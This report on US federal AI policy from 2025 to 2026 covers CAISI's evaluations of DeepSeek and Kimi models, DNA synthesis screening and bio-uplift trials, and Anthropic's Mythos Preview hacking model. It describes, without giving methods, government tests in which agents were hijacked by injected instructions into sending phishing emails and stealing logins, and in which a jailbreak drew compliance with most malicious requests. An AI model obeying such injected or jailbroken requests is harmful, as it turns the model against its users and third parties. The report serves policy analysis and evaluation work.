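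### The case against the "doomers"

Trump's officials argued that safety rules help large companies keep out small ones. Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. That October, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in criticizing its co-founder Jack Clark, who had published an essay describing AI as "more akin to something grown than something made".

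Sacks also spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, argued that safety groups were angry about losing influence and were trying to use California to impose rules on the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

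This approach reflected a judgement about how AI was developing. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) described Sacks as seeing a "goldilocks" situation, in which AI was improving gradually in a competitive market and the predictions of destruction and mass unemployment had turned out wrong. If so, the main danger was losing the market to someone else. Sacks told a conference that October that only China had the talent, resources and expertise to beat the United States in AI, and warned that a patchwork of state rules could put the US lead at risk.

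The argument that regulation protects large companies is weak against the 2023 order, which required almost no start-ups to report. It is stronger against a licensing system, which could keep a start-up out altogether. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency at leading AI developers, fits Sacks's argument poorly. Nolan reported that Anthropic was the only major developer to back it, and a law that protected all the large companies should have had more support from them. It could still have favoured Anthropic over its rivals if Anthropic already did most of what the law required.

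Albergotti thought Clark and Dario Amodei sincerely believed what they said. He also cited Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but called the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway. Neither view settles whether the warnings were right, and a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is accurate.

The argument about China depends on how much a given rule slows developers. An American laboratory would hardly have lost its lead by filling in a quarterly report, though it might have by waiting a long time for permission. The administration's chip policy also fitted the argument poorly. Amodei wanted stricter limits on chip sales to China, and Sacks was a prominent supporter of looser ones. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, noted that officials had justified renewed sales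 of Nvidia's H20 chip by saying Chinese companies should build on American technology. The researchers expected the sales to help those companies win customers abroad without doing much to slow Chinese chipmakers.

### CAISI's new remit

Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025 kept the institute's work on hacking, biology and chemical weapons and added tasks related to foreign competition. CAISI was to compare American and "adversary" models, track how widely people used foreign ones, and look for backdoors, which are hidden functions that let an outsider control or spy on a system. It would also help resist what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick asked for tests of risky capabilities but, unlike Biden's 2024 memorandum, did not specify that they should take place before a model's release.

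Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His organisation, ARI, had predicted in January that the body would at least need a name that emphasised innovation and American leadership. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised both that national security standards would no longer limit innovators and that CAISI would hold AI systems to those standards. MacKenzie's reading fits CAISI's list of tasks better. But CAISI now had to promote American AI as well as judge it, which is a reason to look closely at its comparisons of American and Chinese models.

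### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 models. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of scored tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

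The gap was wider on security. In one test, CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those built on American frontier models, and in a simulated environment they sent phishing emails and stole login details. In another test, which used a common jailbreaking technique to word requests so that models would not refuse them, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

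In December CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
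| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

Kimi was clearly behind the best American model in hacking and software engineering but narrowly ahead in one mathematics test. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. That description fits Cybench, where the two tied, but Kimi's gain of nearly 14 points on CVE-Bench was more than modest. The table also understates the American lead because its American models were no longer the newest.

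Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". Such language is a reason to be suspicious of the evaluation, and some of the findings do depend on choices CAISI made, most clearly the cost comparison. In May 2026 CAISI found that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was cheaper than its American comparator on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The comparator, GPT-5.4 mini, was the only American model that met CAISI's criteria, and CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved.

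The same evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. Those are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate, although outsiders can't easily check results from private tests.

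To calculate the lag, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI converted the abilities into scores. A 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

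A single score per model leaves out large differences between skills, which matter when judging whether a model is dangerous. DeepSeek V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but on CAISI's hacking test it scored an estimated 32% against GPT-5.5's 71%. An official worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the hacking scores than from the eight-month average.

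The jailbreaking figures also need careful interpretation, because people can download these Chinese models and run them on their own machines. In a 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI acknowledged that users who do this can bypass a model's safeguards, however robust. What a model can do without safeguards therefore matters more for catastrophic risk than how well it resists jailbreaking.

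CAISI tested this more directly in July 2026, in the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers asked Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so 20 times on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. They also warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

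Lutnick had named biosecurity and chemical weapons among CAISI's priorities, but the key findings CAISI announced for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 in 2025 covered neither. CAISI's published work on foreign models in its first year was more useful for judging competition, espionage and hacking than for judging whether a terrorist could use those models to make a weapon.

### Frontier models in the AI Action Plan

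The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The text, reproduced as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section near the end on making the government a leader in evaluating national security risks from frontier models. It states that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Much of the substance resembles Biden's 2023 order, but without that order's obligations.

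| | 2023 order | Action Plan's section on evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, with a focus on help to non-experts | The same four, plus explosives |
| Hacking | Automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws | Cyberattacks in general |
| Loss of control | Models that evade human oversight through deception | Not mentioned |
| Models covered | A legal definition and computing thresholds | "The most powerful AI systems" |
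| Developers' role | Must report to the government | Partners in CAISI's evaluations |

Officials gave a new reason for testing. They argued that because the United States leads in AI, dangers found in American models show what foreign adversaries will soon have. This let an administration committed to AI dominance justify testing American models without accusing the companies that made them of recklessness. The argument is sound if the lead is short and testers have access to the newest models.

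Elsewhere in the plan, the White House recommended research on understanding and controlling AI systems, stronger cyber defences and stricter synthesis screening. It also encouraged developers to publish model weights, but left the decision "fundamentally up to the developer". Biden's officials had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, but had asked the government to keep watching for signs that published weights were becoming too dangerous. The plan's passage on open models discusses only their benefits.

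Some of the plan was symbolic. The White House told NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the guidance did not specifically mention misinformation.

Axios (2025) read the plan as permission for industry to move as fast as it liked. Many safety researchers were more positive. LawAI approved of CAISI's role in setting standards and of the proposals on evaluation, and ARI identified six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk. IAPS called the plan "a very promising start" and counted 17 mentions of CAISI, whose survival had been in doubt until June.

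These judgements are compatible, since the plan gave agencies more to do and required almost nothing of developers. IAPS staff criticised the plan for this. One wanted more transparency from American companies and legal protection for employees who report dangers. Two others thought the emphasis on beating China obscured a threat to both countries from "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". Jenny Marron, the institute's policy director, noted that the three executive orders issued with the plan all promoted AI development and none dealt with security. She also doubted that agencies could carry out the security measures after cuts to their staff and budgets. Congress had not established CAISI in law, so a later commerce secretary could close it.

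### The December order and state laws on catastrophic risk

With no federal requirements in force, states began to write their own. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

In the July plan, the White House said that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. Trump took a harder line on 11 December, after Congress declined to block state rules. In an order printed in the Federal Register, he accused Biden of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and set out to replace state rules with a single national policy.

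Trump could not cancel state laws by executive order, and the law firm Baker Botts confirmed that his order did not invalidate any. The order instead told federal agencies to pressure the states. The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" laws for the task force and attach conditions to broadband funding. The California and New York laws therefore stayed valid unless a court or Congress decided otherwise, but other states had a reason to hesitate. Platformer noted reports that Trump officials had pressed Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency.

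By late April 2026 the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for listing the onerous state laws, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, which Trump had asked to consider a national AI reporting and transparency standard that would override conflicting state laws. The commission could not begin until 90 days after the department identified the onerous laws.

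## How has policy dealt with AI-enabled biological weapons?

Biden and Trump both tried to limit the risk mainly by controlling purchases of made-to-order DNA and RNA. In 2024 Biden's officials set conditions for buyers who receive federal research money. Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. His White House published it 15 months late, and it will not take full effect until October 2027. No federal law requires companies to screen orders from private buyers. There is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer biological questions, but little evidence so far that it helps them succeed in a laboratory.

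### Why officials want to check DNA orders

A would-be attacker needs knowledge and materials. Governments can do little to stop someone learning from a model on their own computer, especially if that person has removed its refusals. But no model can supply the genetic material. Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence will probably have to order DNA from a company or use a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. A seller can check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer is a genuine researcher.

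Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, and it requires no action by AI developers. Its main weakness is that some sellers may not screen. AI could also help people evade screening, so the software has to keep improving.

US policy on nucleic acid screening predates the concern about chatbots. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, the industry updated its own standards in 2017, and the government revised its guidance in 2023.

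### Biden's conditions on research money

In his 2023 order, Biden set a lower reporting threshold for biological models than for other models and commissioned two studies of how AI might affect biological threats, one from the Department of Homeland Security and one from the National Academies. The department published its report in 2024, and the Academies published theirs in March 2025, after Biden had left office.

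Biden also told OSTP, the White House science office, to write a framework for synthesis screening, and told agencies that fund biological research to make compliance a condition of funding. OSTP published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) on 29 April 2024, almost exactly on schedule. ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, explains in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that recipients of federal life sciences money had to buy their DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework.

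This condition gave suppliers a good commercial reason to screen, since universities are important customers. But the framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare their own compliance, and it did not cover buyers without federal money.

### Trump's order of May 2025

The screening framework remained in place after Trump revoked the 2023 order, but on 5 May 2025 he signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), listed it among "inadequate policies that rely on self-reporting", which was a fair criticism of the suppliers' declarations.

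Much of the order was about gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Biden's policy on such research was due to take effect the next day, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Trump gave officials 120 days to replace that policy too, and paused some research in the meantime. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed stronger screening but warned that the order threatened research that protects Americans from disease.

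Trump also asked for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover research without federal funding. ARI's *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) praised this as an acknowledgment that grant conditions could not cover everyone, and urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner.

OSTP missed the deadlines for both replacements. The policy on pathogen research came out in July 2026, about ten months late, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that it also dealt with AI. Some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). In September 2026 the health department still told researchers on its screening web page that agencies would revise or replace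 the 2024 framework, a weak rule that Trump had undermined well before he had a stronger replacement.

### The Action Plan and the UN pledge

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that AI could give malicious people new ways to make dangerous pathogens. It proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Biden had set the same condition, but the plan called for the government to enforce it instead of relying on voluntary declarations. The plan also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, and for CAISI to work with other agencies to develop security tests of AI models.

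Trump made a more ambitious promise to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, saying the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors or formal system for checking compliance. The United States rejected a draft of such a system in 2001.

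Trump did not explain what the AI would examine or who would run it. AI might help analysts search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme. But it could not give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory, and much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The administration does not appear to have presented a working system since.

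### The November 2026 screening policy

The White House finally replaced the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes these main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must have each order above a minimum length screened by a service that NIST has verified.
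- Suppliers must also confirm who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and retain their records for eight years or more.
- Benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

NIST will write the standards and test whether screening services and suppliers meet them. The health department, working with the agriculture department, will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can also count against the researcher's institution.

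The outside tests and penalties make this a much stronger policy than Biden's. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, according to a Chinese-language summary by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some important terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover every route to a dangerous pathogen. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats prevention as one part of a defence that includes detection and response.

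Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, called the policy a big step. Its goal for 2030 is for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that improvements in AI and biotechnology mean many current screening methods may need updating, and accepted that screening might eventually prove less robust than they had hoped.

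### Bills to make screening mandatory

The November policy still does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals that receive no federal money. The White House wants officials to implement it in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism to do this. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

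Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have proposed a Senate bill to close this gap. It would require suppliers to check both orders and customers, according to *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2026). The commerce secretary would write the regulations, according to the bill's text, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A second bipartisan bill reached the House on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026).

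Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. It argues that the law should cover every seller, including exporters, and require binding rules within a year.

### Does AI help people plan an attack?

Researchers usually measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. In an early exercise that RAND published in January 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, reports no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.64), meaning that any difference could easily have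 arisen by chance. The models often refused to help, so the exercise could not show what the teams might have done with the safeguards off.

The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by an average of 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic also found no significant effect in a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts.

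The results began to change in 2025. In March Anthropic reported that AI gave novices a small advantage in planning, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In a later Anthropic trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people using the less capable Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards, including filters for dangerous biological questions and better protection of the model's weights. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July.

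No federal rule required either decision. Both companies said they were acting as a precaution, and neither had shown that its model could enable a novice to produce a biological weapon. But the decisions show that the companies considered the risk serious enough to restrict their own products.

In a 2026 Anthropic trial with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates benefited significantly from using the company's Mythos Preview model. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 without it, though the evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable. Experts start with more knowledge than novices, but they are also better at spotting a model's mistakes, so a model that does little for a beginner may still help them.

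Some developers now ask whether a new model adds anything to what other models already offer, which is a sensible question when people already have access to a capable rival. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how much the American company's Beam model and China's Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. But the trial was small, covered only one pathogen, and its result was not statistically significant. It also involved no laboratory work, so nobody knows whether the plans would have succeeded.

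### Can novices do the laboratory work?

AI models do very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices did not know how to get the best answers from them.

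Laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually gain through practice or by watching others. In a 2025 pilot study, Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees without laboratory experience a harmless task with bacteria. The five who could use an AI model as well as the internet seemed to do somewhat better, but ten people are far too few for a firm conclusion.

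*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters turned off. They worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction apart from safety and AI training.

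Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
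| Grew cells successfully, counting only participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of seeing a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so AI made no measurable difference on the main question. But it probably helped people grow cells, and the AI group got further through most of the steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

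Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have done anything from cutting a novice's chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but much weaker evidence that they had no effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project, all of which would make a real attack harder. But an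 attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training or a better model.

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives more reason to be cautious about the result. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice in their conversations with participants. SecureBio and RAND researchers found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Better chatbots may not help much if lack of practical skill was the main obstacle in 2025, but if bad advice was also an obstacle, the same trial could have a different result today. Only another laboratory trial with current models could settle this.

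Even a clear trial result would not establish how likely an attack is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a future trial showing a fivefold benefit from AI would be associated with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is an informed guess, since few people have attempted biological attacks and a laboratory trial cannot measure how many more people would want to attempt one.

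### Why the parties agreed, and what that achieved

Screening has unusually broad support. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes this to both parties' concern for national security, industry backing for binding rules, and recent biosecurity incidents. The COVID-19 pandemic probably helped too, because Republicans who suspected the virus came from a laboratory already wanted stricter control of dangerous research.

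Many DNA companies already pay to screen orders, so a universal rule would impose the same costs on competitors that don't. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory screening would give companies that meet American standards a competitive advantage. Such a rule fits Trump's aim of American dominance better than one that might delay an AI model. A check on a DNA order is also harder to portray as censorship, which is how Ted Cruz portrayed AI safety rules.

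AI companies have even less reason to object. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Their support is useful, but the AI executives were asking Congress to regulate another industry, so it is weak evidence of what rules they would accept for their own models.

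Despite the broad support, the government acted slowly. OSTP took 18 months to finish a task that Trump had given it 90 days to do. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work on the National Security Council staff, resigned in July 2025, shortly before the deadline. His departure may have contributed to the delay but cannot explain all of it.

A lack of funding could now cause more delay. NIST has to write standards, verify screening services and test suppliers before October 2027, but the policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted the money would arrive in time. Trump had proposed cutting NIST's budget by $325 million in 2025, although Congress has the final say on spending. Esvelt expected a heavy workload for biosafety staff at research institutions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes a broader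 problem, a federal system that cannot detect or respond to some kinds of biological threat.

The agreement is also much broader on DNA than on AI models. CAISI can test a model's biological abilities if the developer cooperates, but the threshold in Trump's June 2026 order is based only on hacking ability.

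## How has policy dealt with AI-enabled hacking and attacks on critical infrastructure?

Until April 2026, US policy on AI and hacking consisted mostly of guidance, research and plans for sharing information. That month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Eight weeks later, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The government could probably test a model in that time, but the flaws it finds would probably take longer to repair.

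### Why the same model helps attackers and defenders

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Defenders and attackers look for zero-days in the same way, by studying a program, guessing where it might fail and writing code to check the guess. Defenders then report the flaw, while attackers use it. A developer therefore can't easily build an AI model that is good at defence but useless for attack.

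This is why it matters who gets access first. Even with an early start, defenders need time, because the software's maker has to write a patch and every user has to install it. The patch also helps attackers because it "provides a roadmap to the bug", according to Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. Attackers can study what changed and target machines whose owners haven't updated.

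Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, a hospital that lets an AI agent change its network risks shutting down its own equipment, which an attacker doesn't have to worry about. In the longer run defenders may gain more, since developers can use the same models to write software with fewer flaws.

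### Policy before Mythos

In the 2023 order, Biden told the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess every year how AI might make it more vulnerable to breakdowns, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The Department of Homeland Security used the first assessments to write guidelines, which it published in April 2024. They covered attackers who use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI that fails because of poor design or installation. Only the first category covered hackers' use of AI, and operators did not have to follow the guidelines.

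The department also set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board that month. Its 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with infrastructure operators and civil rights leaders. In November 2024 the department, working with the board, published a voluntary framework dividing responsibility for safe AI among cloud companies, developers, operators and others. In January 2025, Trump's officials dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board's.

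The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, achieved more. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws. The government therefore had good evidence, eight months before Mythos, that AI could do this work cheaply.

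Four days before leaving office, Biden ordered a trial of AI defences for energy infrastructure and a Pentagon programme to use advanced models in cyber defence. Trump removed both requirements in June 2025 but kept narrower ones, such as sharing data with researchers and having agencies cover flaws in AI software in their routine security work.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre, led by Homeland Security, through which infrastructure operators would share information about AI-related threats. In March 2026 Trump released a cyber strategy that called for closer coordination with companies and for offensive and defensive operations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). But Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) reported that cybersecurity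 had not initially been a high priority for the administration, which is consistent with the cuts of June 2025.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

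Anthropic was describing its own product, but the makers of all three pieces of software had already patched these flaws, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. Anthropic attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning. If that is right, any company that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking, even unintentionally.

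Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges that required breaking into a system and retrieving hidden data. No model could complete a challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack that testers later gave to China's Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

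Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control technology. It got stuck in the office computers, so the failure showed little about how well it could attack a power station. Neither simulated network had active defenders or penalised the model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

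Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. When it announced this, Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. For many of these it published only a cryptographic fingerprint, which hid the details from attackers but would let Anthropic prove later that it had known about the flaw.

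A private company had thus decided which banks and software makers would get a head start. OpenAI soon did much the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities.

### The government's reaction

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives to discuss the AI model Mythos, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. By early May, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, Platformer reported.

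The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. It cited security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the added companies and government users, which Anthropic denied. Wider access could weaken or strengthen security, because each new company gives attackers another possible route to the model but also adds a defender. Meanwhile, one group of officials was removing Anthropic's models from federal agencies because of the dispute over military use, while another was trying to get Mythos into more agencies.

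Some officials considered much stricter rules than Trump eventually adopted. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models in somewhat the same way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the administration had also considered a draft requiring early government access to new models, an approach that 82% of voters favoured in a YouGov poll.

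Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer, conservative activists from Trump's political base, were also pressing for a mandatory review, according to The Next Web's *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week*. David Sacks opposed it. He had left his post as Trump's AI adviser by then but still had influence with the president.

### The signing Trump called off

By 20 May the measures in the draft order were voluntary, and Trump was due to sign it the next day in front of technology executives. He cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026).

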